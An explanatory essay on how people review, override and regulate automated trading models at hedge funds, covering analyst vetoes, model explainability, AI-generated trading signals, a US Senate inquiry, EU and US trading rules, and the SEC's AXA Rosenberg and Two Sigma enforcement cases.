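Totals can hide faults. If wrong prices lead a model to buy $5m too much of one bank and short $5m too much of another, the fund's net exposure to banks doesn't change, and a report of exposure by industry will look normal. But if 200 purchases are each within their limits and all in internet companies, only someone looking at totals would notice, as Renaissance's head of risk control did before the crash of 2000.

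Managers may not know which algorithms are running. According to ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge*, an article on Borch's research, many algorithmic trading firms make their teams compete with one another, and managers struggle to keep track of what each team is building and how the systems interact. One team's algorithm could sell 10,000 shares to another's. The firm would own the same number of shares as before, but it would have paid trading costs twice and might have broken the law.

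Committees depend even more on what others choose to tell them. Hansen and Borch borrow the term "uncertainty absorption" from the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon. It means that people in an organisation pass on their conclusions without the evidence, so recipients have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

A committee might read in a risk report that last month's loss was a 1-in-1,000 event. If the analyst used a bell curve to calculate that figure, such losses may be far more common, in which case this one is much weaker evidence that the model is broken. By choosing the curve, the analyst has largely made the committee's decision, perhaps without realising it.

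People close to the trades can lack basic totals too. An interviewee of Beunza and colleagues had asked a fund's head of trading about slippage, the gap between the estimated and actual cost of a trade. She said zero, then guessed one basis point, or 0.01%. If a fund trades $100m a day, each basis point of slippage costs it about $2.5m a year. The story is second-hand, and the interviewee told it while comparing his own expertise favourably with other people's.

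### Robeco's last look

Robeco, a Dutch asset manager, has an analyst check every purchase in its quantitative credit funds. Before a fund buys a company's debt, the analyst asks, "Did the model do anything stupid?" Patrick Houweling, a portfolio manager and researcher there, told Institutional Investor that the process is 95% systematic and that analysts contribute the last 5%. He gives fraud and lawsuits as examples of risks that are hard to quantify.

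The analysts look only for risks that the model doesn't already measure, so that they don't count the same fact twice. If the model has already marked a company down for its heavy debts, an analyst who rejects the company for the same reason gives debt more weight than the researchers found it deserved. But an analyst who assumes that the model has accounted for debt may not notice that the debt figure is missing a zero, so someone else has to check the data.

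Human vetoes are useful in debt investing because a lender can lose far more than it can gain. A bond might pay 2 percentage points more than government debt but lose 60 points if the company defaults. If the fund buys government debt instead, vetoes break even when one vetoed company in 31 defaults. If it can buy a similar company's bond that pays 1.9 points more than government debt, a mistaken veto costs only 0.1 points, and vetoes break even when about one in 600 is correct.

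An analyst who reviews only proposed purchases can't correct the model's other mistakes. If the model wrongly rejects a sound company, she has no purchase to review. She also doesn't review a bond the fund already owns when its issuer gets into trouble, unless the fund is about to buy more.

Robeco's method would be impractical at the imaginary stock fund. Reviewing 5,000 orders a day at ten minutes each would take more than 100 analysts working eight-hour days. At $100 an hour, each review would cost about $17, while an ordinary trade has an expected profit of $40. Delay may cost even more. A bond fund that plans to hold for a year loses almost nothing by waiting an afternoon, but when a model predicts that a price will rise steadily over the next 20 minutes, a ten-minute review gives up half the gain.

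A fast fund has to let code pick out the few orders that a person will see. Suppose one order in 10,000 is faulty, and the code catches nearly all the faulty ones but also flags 1% of the good ones. On 5,000 orders a day, the reviewer gets about 50 false alarms daily and a real fault every other day. With about a hundred false alarms for each real fault, she may well start approving every order she sees. The fund can set the filter to flag fewer orders, but then more faults will get through.

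### Time, information and authority

People at systematic funds seem to reject ideas far more often than trades. Matthew Sargaison, then Man AHL's co-chief executive, said in *Quant hedge fund of the year* that fewer than one idea in ten got past test trading, and that the firm had recently been rejecting more research than ever. The firm had also turned down some markets, such as Australian electricity, because a few active players dominated them.

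| What people review | Time they have | What they can see | A known refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, such as a new signal or market | Weeks or months | The reasoning, the backtest and test trades | Man AHL rejects more than nine ideas in ten |
| A live model | Minutes in a breakdown, months in a slow decline | Results, risk and the state of the system | Tyler's head of trading stopped the system |
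| A single trade | From a fraction of a second to a few hours | The order, its price and recent news | Robeco's analysts can object to a purchase |

Rejecting research is also easier because no live position depends on it, and nobody has to explain a missed profit to investors. But research reviewers may be short of time. In *The virtue of simplicity*, Hansen (2020) recalls a 2018 conference where someone asked a data scientist from a clearing bank why his team had run so few tests on a machine-learning model, and he replied, "Because it works. And I have deadlines too!"

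Tyler's procedure makes clear who was in charge, but hedge funds' public statements rarely do. Even an analyst with formal permission to override the model may not use it. If she blocks a profitable trade, she has to defend her decision alone, but if she lets a bad one through, she can blame the model. She has little reason to block any trade unless the fund's managers treat both mistakes alike.

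Rob Carver, a former Man AHL manager, writes in *Computers vs Humans* that even firmly committed systematic managers occasionally tinker with their systems. He lists several verbs for this: "meddle, risk manage, refit or improve". The term a fund uses affects its records, because a fund that logs a sudden cut in its positions as risk management could honestly report no overrides that year.

Carver prefers the reverse, where a person decides to buy a particular share and a system then sets the size of the position, adjusts it and decides when to sell. He recommends this to people who are good at picking trades but bad at sticking to a plan. The person makes her decision before the trade has lost any money, and can't reverse it if the trade starts losing.

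Poor data are probably not why firms publish so little about their overrides. Sargaison said that Man AHL had meticulously recorded every interaction with the market. A firm that stores that much could also store the model's output before each human change, who made the change and why.

### Models that people can't explain

People treated financial models with caution long before machine learning. Hansen and Borch quote the sociologist Ekaterina Svetlova's study of the models investors use to value companies. The results depend on assumptions about future cash flows, which depend on things the models leave out, such as oil prices and tax policy. Investors weigh these factors differently, so they use the models with judgement. But Svetlova studied people who treat a model's output as advice, like the trader in Simons's example who follows it only if he likes it. A systematic fund lets the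 model trade, so its staff need to know when to stop it.

Quants told Hansen that they want a "feel" for a machine-learning model but don't need to explain its every detail. He takes this to mean understanding the model's basic logic and being able to interpret its output. Many quants prefer simple models for this reason and cite Ockham's razor, the principle that one shouldn't add unnecessary complications.

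An example from Sargaison shows how quickly a reviewer can lose a feel for a model as signals are added. A 2% fall may be a chance to buy if it comes in the middle of a six-month rise, but a warning if the market has been flat and noisy. If two signals can each be up, flat or down, there are nine combinations, and a reviewer can check by eye that the model does something sensible in each. Six such signals have 729 combinations, which is too many to check this way.

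Faults are harder to recognise in a neural network than in a simple trend model. If a trend model sells copper after a small dip in a strong rise, a reviewer should suspect a bug, because the model isn't supposed to do that. If a neural network makes the same sale, it may have a bug, or it may have found a pattern that she doesn't know about. She doesn't know what the network should do, so she has nothing to compare the sale with.

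Some managers refuse to use a model at all. A quant at a large British hedge fund told Hansen and Borch about a model that had done well in ten years of backtests and was "the best we had ever done". Senior managers wouldn't trade it because nobody could explain where its predictions came from. Hansen and Borch also cite reports that Man Group and the asset manager BlackRock shelved machine-learning models for similar reasons.

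The British managers had some reason to reject the model, because spectacular backtests can come from overfitting, in which a complicated model treats random noise in past data as a pattern. Twelve of the 45 machine-learning users whom Hansen and Borch interviewed mentioned this danger. But a simple model with a persuasive story can also be wrong, and nobody has reported what the rejected model would have earned.

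Man AHL traded its first machine-learning model with its own money for a year before giving it clients' money, according to *Quant hedge fund of the year*, and built tools to examine how the model would behave in different situations. A year is long enough to find software faults and learn how the model reacts, but too short to show much about whether it makes money. If annual returns follow a bell curve, a good model with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has an 84% chance of a profitable year, compared with 50% for a worthless model with no costs.

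*Robo traders not so different from us, says Man AHL risk chief* reports the risk chief's comparison of machine-learning algorithms to human portfolio managers, and his view that people just have to get to know them. The comparison works well for limits, because a risk chief can cap positions, watch losses and check for unusual trading without knowing how either a manager or an algorithm makes decisions. It works less well for explanations, because only the manager can be asked for her reasons, though she may give the wrong ones. Researchers can instead test a neural network by feeding it thousands of slightly different market scenarios and seeing when its trades change, which would be impractical with a person.

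Leda Braga, who runs the hedge fund Systematica, stresses in *Man and machine need each other* that people and robots make different errors. If she is right, a reviewer used to watching people may look for the wrong errors. That reviewer would recognise a manager doubling her bets to win back losses, but might miss an algorithm making the same small mistake in 300 markets at once.

*Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability* (Borch and Min, 2022) studies one trading firm's attempts to explain its neural network's predictions, and compares the relationship between staff and system to companionship between species. This fits the idea of getting to know an algorithm, but familiarity can also make people trust a system more than they should. *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* (Borch, 2022) draws on 213 interviews and finds that machine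 learning changes the risks that come from not knowing enough, particularly when markets change dramatically. A reviewer who got to know a model in calm markets may understand it least during such changes, when she most needs to decide whether to override it.

People can limit what a system may do without understanding why it trades as it does. ScienceNordic calls such limits a "straight jacket". But it is hard to choose the right limits for a system that nobody understands. For example, a $100m fund might cap its copper position at $50m in either direction. A model that switched between those two limits every day would stay within the cap while trading $100m a day. At 0.02% of the amount traded, its trading costs would be about $5m a year, or 5% of the fund. A cap on daily trading would stop this, but someone would have to foresee the problem to set one.

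### When software proposes the signals

Firms are now automating parts of the research that people used to do. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), Borch's latest book describes models that generate their own trading strategies as "trading automatons", which can be opaque even to their designers. Man Group's AlphaGPT, which became public in 2025, automates an earlier step by proposing the signals themselves. People still have to approve a signal before it trades, but they review the research only once, and an approved signal may then produce thousands of trades that nobody looks at individually.

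The Transcript Desk reported that AI agents at Man Group had produced 15 to 20 trading models that passed human review. The number that failed would be more informative, because approving 15 of 20 candidates may mean the review is close to a formality, while approving 15 of 2,000 would suggest it is strict.

Automated research can swamp reviewers with worthless ideas that pass backtests. Imagine a team that tests 40 ideas a year, of which four are genuine. Its backtest passes 80% of genuine ideas and 5% of worthless ones, so about five pass, and nearly two-thirds of those are genuine. Suppose software then tests 4,000 ideas, and only 1% are genuine because it tries almost everything. About 230 pass, and only 14% of those are genuine. A reviewer who spends two days on each has about two years of work, most of it on ideas she should reject.

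The fund would do better to make the backtest stricter. If only one worthless idea in 1,000 could pass, about four worthless and eleven genuine ideas would reach her, but 21 more genuine ideas would fail the backtest.

A reviewer may also find it harder to spot bad ideas. When senior managers at the British hedge fund asked where the money was coming from, their quants had no answer. A language model can write a plausible economic reason for almost any pattern, so an explanation no longer distinguishes a good signal from a bad one. The reviewer has to ask for something that could prove the explanation wrong, such as a prediction about a market the software hasn't tested.

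Backtests become less reliable when a language model proposes the ideas, because the model may have learned from text written after the events in the test. If its training data run to 2025, it might suggest buying companies that supply data centres and then test the idea on prices from 2015 to 2025. The result would depend on hindsight even if the code were flawless. The reviewer can avoid this by waiting for results from after the training data end, but that gives up much of the speed that made the software attractive.

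Russell Korgaonkar, Man AHL's chief investment officer, told Martinez in *The Big Interview with Man AHL CIO* that he expected AI to bring "a slow evolution" in investing. Human approval could be one reason it stays slow. A firm that wants more signals from the same software can hire more reviewers, give each signal less attention or approve some automatically, but only hiring more reviewers keeps the review as thorough.

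A fund could test its reviewers by mixing decoy signals, made from random numbers but with good backtests, among the real candidates. If a reviewer approves 30 of 50 decoys and 30 of 50 signals that later prove genuine, her review only delays trading. If she approves 10 of the decoys and 40 of the genuine signals, she is improving what the fund trades. She could learn whether her reviews help within a year or two because she makes enough decisions to measure, unlike a manager who intervenes only in crises.

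## What official inquiries, rules and enforcement cases show

Officials can demand emails, code and trading records to check a firm's account of how it reviews its models, whereas sociologists can only ask. Officials tend to use that power after something has gone wrong, so enforcement cases contain much about failures and very little about normal practice. When officials ask about normal practice, they often rely on what firms choose to tell them, as a US Senate inquiry did in 2024.

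### Six funds answer the Senate

In June 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee reported on how hedge funds use AI in trading. They had questioned six firms, ranging from Citadel, with $63bn of investment capital, to a start-up trading less than $10m of its own money. All six said that people review their systems and trading decisions, but none defined a point at which a person must intervene.

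Renaissance told the staff that people monitor its trades and results "around the clock". Researchers can propose changes to its three trading systems, and several layers of people approve a change before it goes live. The firm writes legal limits into the code and tracks orders from machine-learning systems the same way as orders from human traders. The staff's account doesn't cover what the people monitoring the systems may do when they dislike what they see, although the firm's legal filing lists some grounds for intervening.

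Bridgewater Associates calls its models "expert systems" because each automates a particular person's expertise. At the time, it used machine learning only to help staff estimate trading costs. Its employees oversee the inputs and outputs of any such system, and a working group must approve any use of AI for trading decisions. Citadel said it didn't use machine learning for fully automated trading, partly because it thought the tools weren't good enough, but it did use some machine-learning signals in its strategies.

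At WorldQuant, whose founder sold everything in August 2007, researchers write small predictive models called alphas. Those that pass review go into a library, and portfolio managers combine them into strategies. A manager may use machine learning to find the best combination, but she reviews the result before it goes through the usual testing and approval.

The two youngest firms described themselves more cautiously than their publicity did. Numerai builds its portfolios from stock predictions that outsiders submit in a daily tournament. It told the staff that it doesn't do "AI trading", which it defined as fully autonomous systems placing trades, but the staff also cite a magazine article that describes an AI system there choosing every trade. AI Capital Management, the start-up, said its tools don't make decisions for traders and that it prefers models small enough to understand, but its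 website advertised an approach "deprived of human emotion".

Most of this review takes place before a model goes live or after it has traded. A fund where people approve each model once and never intervene in its trades could truthfully give the same answer as a fund where a manager reads every order. All six also said that they generally don't let machine learning trade independently of people, but "independently" is just as vague, because people wrote the code and so in one sense no model is independent of them.

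The finding that nobody defined a point for intervention is weaker than it looks, because the staff were asking about AI, not overrides, and a fund may have an internal threshold that it didn't mention. Their evidence on the funds' practices came mostly from the funds' own letters and briefings. A firm has good reason to be accurate with a Senate committee, but also to stress human control when that committee is considering new regulation.

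The staff had stronger evidence about disclosure, because documents given to investors are easier to check than private practice. The funds tested their systems at different times and with different people, and none told investors how or when. Renaissance said it discusses its use of AI with investors who ask, and typically tells them that it has used machine learning for over 30 years. An investor couldn't learn from that answer who can stop a trade.

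Three of the staff's seven recommendations bear directly on human review. The staff wanted regulators to set minimum standards for testing, for tracking changes to live systems and for the role of people. They wanted funds to tell investors what they test, how often and with what results. They also wanted standard audits and a lasting record of every trade in which AI played any part.

Such a record would leave out any trade that somebody blocked. If the copper fund's model produced a $5m order and a manager stopped it, the order would not appear in a log of completed trades.

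The recommendations soon lost much of their political support. One was that Congress write President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI into law, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment advisers, withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest. The staff had treated that proposal as a first step, though it wouldn't have settled when a person must step in.

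### Stopping an order and judging a trade

The Senate staff found no US rule on whether or when a person must take part in a trading decision. European rules on algorithmic trading are more detailed, but they mainly concern whether a firm can control its orders.

The main text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard that Britain kept after leaving the EU. It requires a firm to be able to withdraw some or all of its orders when necessary, which is the kill switch described earlier. The firm must also monitor its algorithms in real time. Before deploying one, according to the British version in the FCA's handbook, it must set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the size and price of its orders, its positions and the number of venues it uses. (The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, is Britain's market regulator.)

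Once a year the firm has to assess its algorithms, its controls and how it approves them, and test whether they would withstand stress. Risk staff write a validation report, senior management approves it, and the firm has to correct any deficiencies. The review does not require an algorithm to be profitable, so a firm could pass with one that loses money every day, as long as it trades in an orderly way.

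The standard applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, but the EU directive behind it generally exempts managers of investment funds unless they trade as direct members of an exchange. A hedge fund that sends its orders through a broker is therefore mostly outside the standard, although a broker that gives the fund electronic access to the exchange has to control those orders.

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, also puts the duty on the broker. A broker with access to an exchange must have automatic controls that block orders that exceed a preset credit limit or look like mistakes. The broker must control these itself, so the fund can't switch them off. The broker can check an order's size and the fund's credit, but not whether the trade is a good one.

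American fund managers have a broader duty to act in their clients' interests and disclose material facts. The table compares how these rules would apply to two orders from the copper fund.

| Rule | Whom it binds | An order for $500m of copper, caused by a coding slip | A correct order for $5m that a manager thinks unwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK standard | Investment firms, and fund managers that are members of an exchange | Preset limits should block it, and staff must be able to cancel it | No duty to stop it |
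| US market access rule | The fund's broker | The broker's controls should block it | No duty to stop it |
| US advisers' duty to clients | The fund's manager | The manager must deal honestly with a material fault | No specific duty to stop it |

The manager may still stop the $5m order if the fund's documents allow it. Regulators simply leave that decision to the firm.

### Ten trading firms under review

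Britain's FCA has also examined how firms apply the standard when nothing has obviously gone wrong. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade their own money. These firms aren't fund managers, but they represent normal practice better than a set of enforcement cases does. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, asked for further data and held meetings.

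All ten firms had adequate controls to check orders before they went out, but responsibility for those controls was sometimes unclear, and compliance staff at some firms didn't understand them well. When a limit blocks an order that a trader considers legitimate, somebody has to decide whether to raise the limit. If no one is clearly responsible for it, the trader who wants the order may make that decision.

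Most firms kept a full inventory of their algorithms, but some inventories didn't name the people approved to operate them. Some firms didn't tell their boards which algorithms had gone live. Firms with better practices sent small pilot trades first and checked them closely. Some also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. A hedge fund could use the same check to catch an override disguised as a parameter update.

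The review is limited as evidence because the FCA mostly writes "some firms" or "many firms" and gives no counts. The review created no new requirements. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had asked two of the ten firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that they will put matters right. The other eight may also have had weaknesses, since all ten received individual feedback.

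### AXA Rosenberg: an error that a few people kept to themselves

None of these order controls would have caught the best-documented fault in a quantitative investment model, which occurred at AXA Rosenberg, an institutional money manager in Orinda, California. The firm was not a hedge fund, but its model made investment decisions largely without human involvement. This account comes mainly from the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011). The SEC's findings are detailed, but no court tested them because the firm settled without admitting or denying them.

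The model had three parts. One estimated how attractive each company's shares were, a risk model estimated how risky they were, and an optimiser balanced the two to recommend a portfolio for each client. The risk model separated risks specific to one company from "common factor" risks, such as those shared by every airline or every company in one country.

In April 2007 the firm's research centre introduced a new risk model, and two programmers wrote the code to connect it to the optimiser. Some components of the risk model reported percentages and others decimals, so a risk of 4% could arrive as 4 or 0.04. The optimiser should have converted the decimals, but the code omitted that step. Nobody independently checked the programmers' work, and the simulations before the launch didn't reveal the mistake.

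A simplified portfolio with 3% company-specific risk and 4% common factor risk shows what this could do. Unrelated risks combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is √(3² + 4²), or 5%. If the optimiser receives the 4% as 0.04 but the 3% as 3, it calculates √(3² + 0.04²), which is almost exactly 3%. If the portfolio then doubles its bets on industries and countries, its true risk rises to about 8.5%, but the optimiser still calculates about 3%. It can therefore concentrate the portfolio in banks or oil companies with almost no increase in calculated risk.

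Each resulting order would have looked normal, because it would have been for a real company's shares, at the market price and probably in an ordinary size. A check on single orders would not have caught the error, which was visible only across whole portfolios. Clients did complain that their portfolios were too exposed to certain industries and were performing badly. But the error was live during the quant quake and the financial crisis, when market turmoil was an easy explanation for poor results.

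In June 2009 an employee at the research centre compared the existing risk model with a planned replacement and got unexpected results. He traced them to the missing conversion, presented his findings at a meeting late that month and argued for an immediate fix. A senior official told the staff to keep quiet, to leave the error until the new risk model was ready, and not to inform the group's chief investment officer. The SEC's first order doesn't name this official, but its *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) identifies him as the firm's co-founder and chairman, who had written the original model.

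| Date | Who learned of the error | State of the portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Late June 2009 | Rosenberg, the research centre's director and a few employees | All affected portfolios still uncorrected |
| Early September 2009 | A London team that was investigating clients' complaints | Still uncorrected |
| Late November 2009 | The group's chief executive | Already corrected, in September for US-managed portfolios and by early November elsewhere |
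| 31 March 2010 | SEC examiners, at the end of their first day in the offices | Corrected |
| 15 April 2010 | Clients | Corrected |

The employee quickly reported what he had found to Rosenberg. The report went no further because Rosenberg had created the model, chaired the firm and owned or controlled 21% of the group. Only he and an informal "micro group" of trusted colleagues had full access to the code, which made it hard for anyone else to find the error. The London team had been testing the model since at least the beginning of 2009 but was only closing in on the cause by August.

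The formal reviewers didn't help either. The investment committee, which rarely met, authorised the correction on 24 September, but some members didn't know there had been an error or that they were approving a fix for it. In early October a director asked about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg answered that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. Staff meanwhile told one client that market volatility was to blame and assured another that the common factor controls were working.

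Under the firm's written rules, any breakdown in risk management that caused an actual loss of $25,000, or a potential loss of $100,000, had to be reported to the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel. A consulting firm later estimated the losses from the error at $216.8m, by calculating how much extra common factor risk each portfolio had carried each month and what that exposure had cost.

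The error harmed 608 of the 1,421 client portfolios. It removed a restraint on risk, so it wouldn't have caused losses in every portfolio. Some clients could have profited from an accidental bet on an industry that rose, and those clients had no reason to complain.

Most of the losses probably came before anyone found the fault. If they had built up evenly from April 2007 to the first correction in September 2009, about a tenth, or $22m, would have come in the three months after the fault was found. The true share is unknown, and portfolios outside the US waited longer for the fix. The lack of independent testing in 2007 may therefore have cost clients more than the silence about the fault in 2009, though the silence was much easier to avoid.

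Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg discovers coding error in risk program* reported that Rosenberg took a 30-day leave while the firm reviewed the matter. The firm later compensated clients for the full estimated loss and paid a $25m penalty. Rosenberg, who also settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid $2.5m and agreed to be barred from the industry. The SEC (2012) called these its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model. It said it had taken no action against a former senior executive because the executive had played a limited part in the concealment, had argued for telling the chief executive, and had been the first to cooperate.

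The remedies mostly concerned who is told about faults. The firm had to bring the research centre under its normal controls, let employees report problems anonymously and hire an outside consultant to examine how it recorded errors and kept old versions of its code. The SEC didn't order the firm to give anyone a veto over the model's trades. A veto would have been little help to a portfolio manager who didn't know the risk figures were wrong.

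### When a manager knows about a fault

In the SEC's view, the firm breached its duty to clients by delaying the correction as well as by hiding the error. This is closer to a duty to intervene than anything in the kill-switch rules, because it applies to the manager and concerns the quality of the model's decisions. A manager who knows that the model isn't doing what clients have been told it does can't easily defend the trades by saying that the model chose them.

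The duty is still narrow. Nothing in the case suggests that a manager must sell copper by hand while the volatility rule adjusts to a jump in volatility. But she would have to act if a coding error made the rule divide every volatility figure by 100.

Man AHL warns that it may leave a malfunction unfixed and undisclosed, which makes it harder for investors to claim later that the firm misled them. It's less clear that the warning would excuse leaving a serious error in place, because in this case the SEC objected to a known, material fault and to false statements about it, not to the ordinary bugs in every large program.

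AXA Rosenberg is also a poor guide to how often people hide faults, because a quant firm that finds an error, fixes it quickly and repays the clients it harmed may never face a public order. The case does show that a determined founder could defeat several layers of review for months.

Fixing a fault quickly requires someone with access to change a live model, but that access is also a risk. The SEC found in 2025 that Two Sigma had failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. It also found that the firm had taken until August 2023 to address weaknesses its staff had recognised by March 2019. Two Sigma repaid the affected funds and accounts $165m and agreed to pay $90m in penalties.
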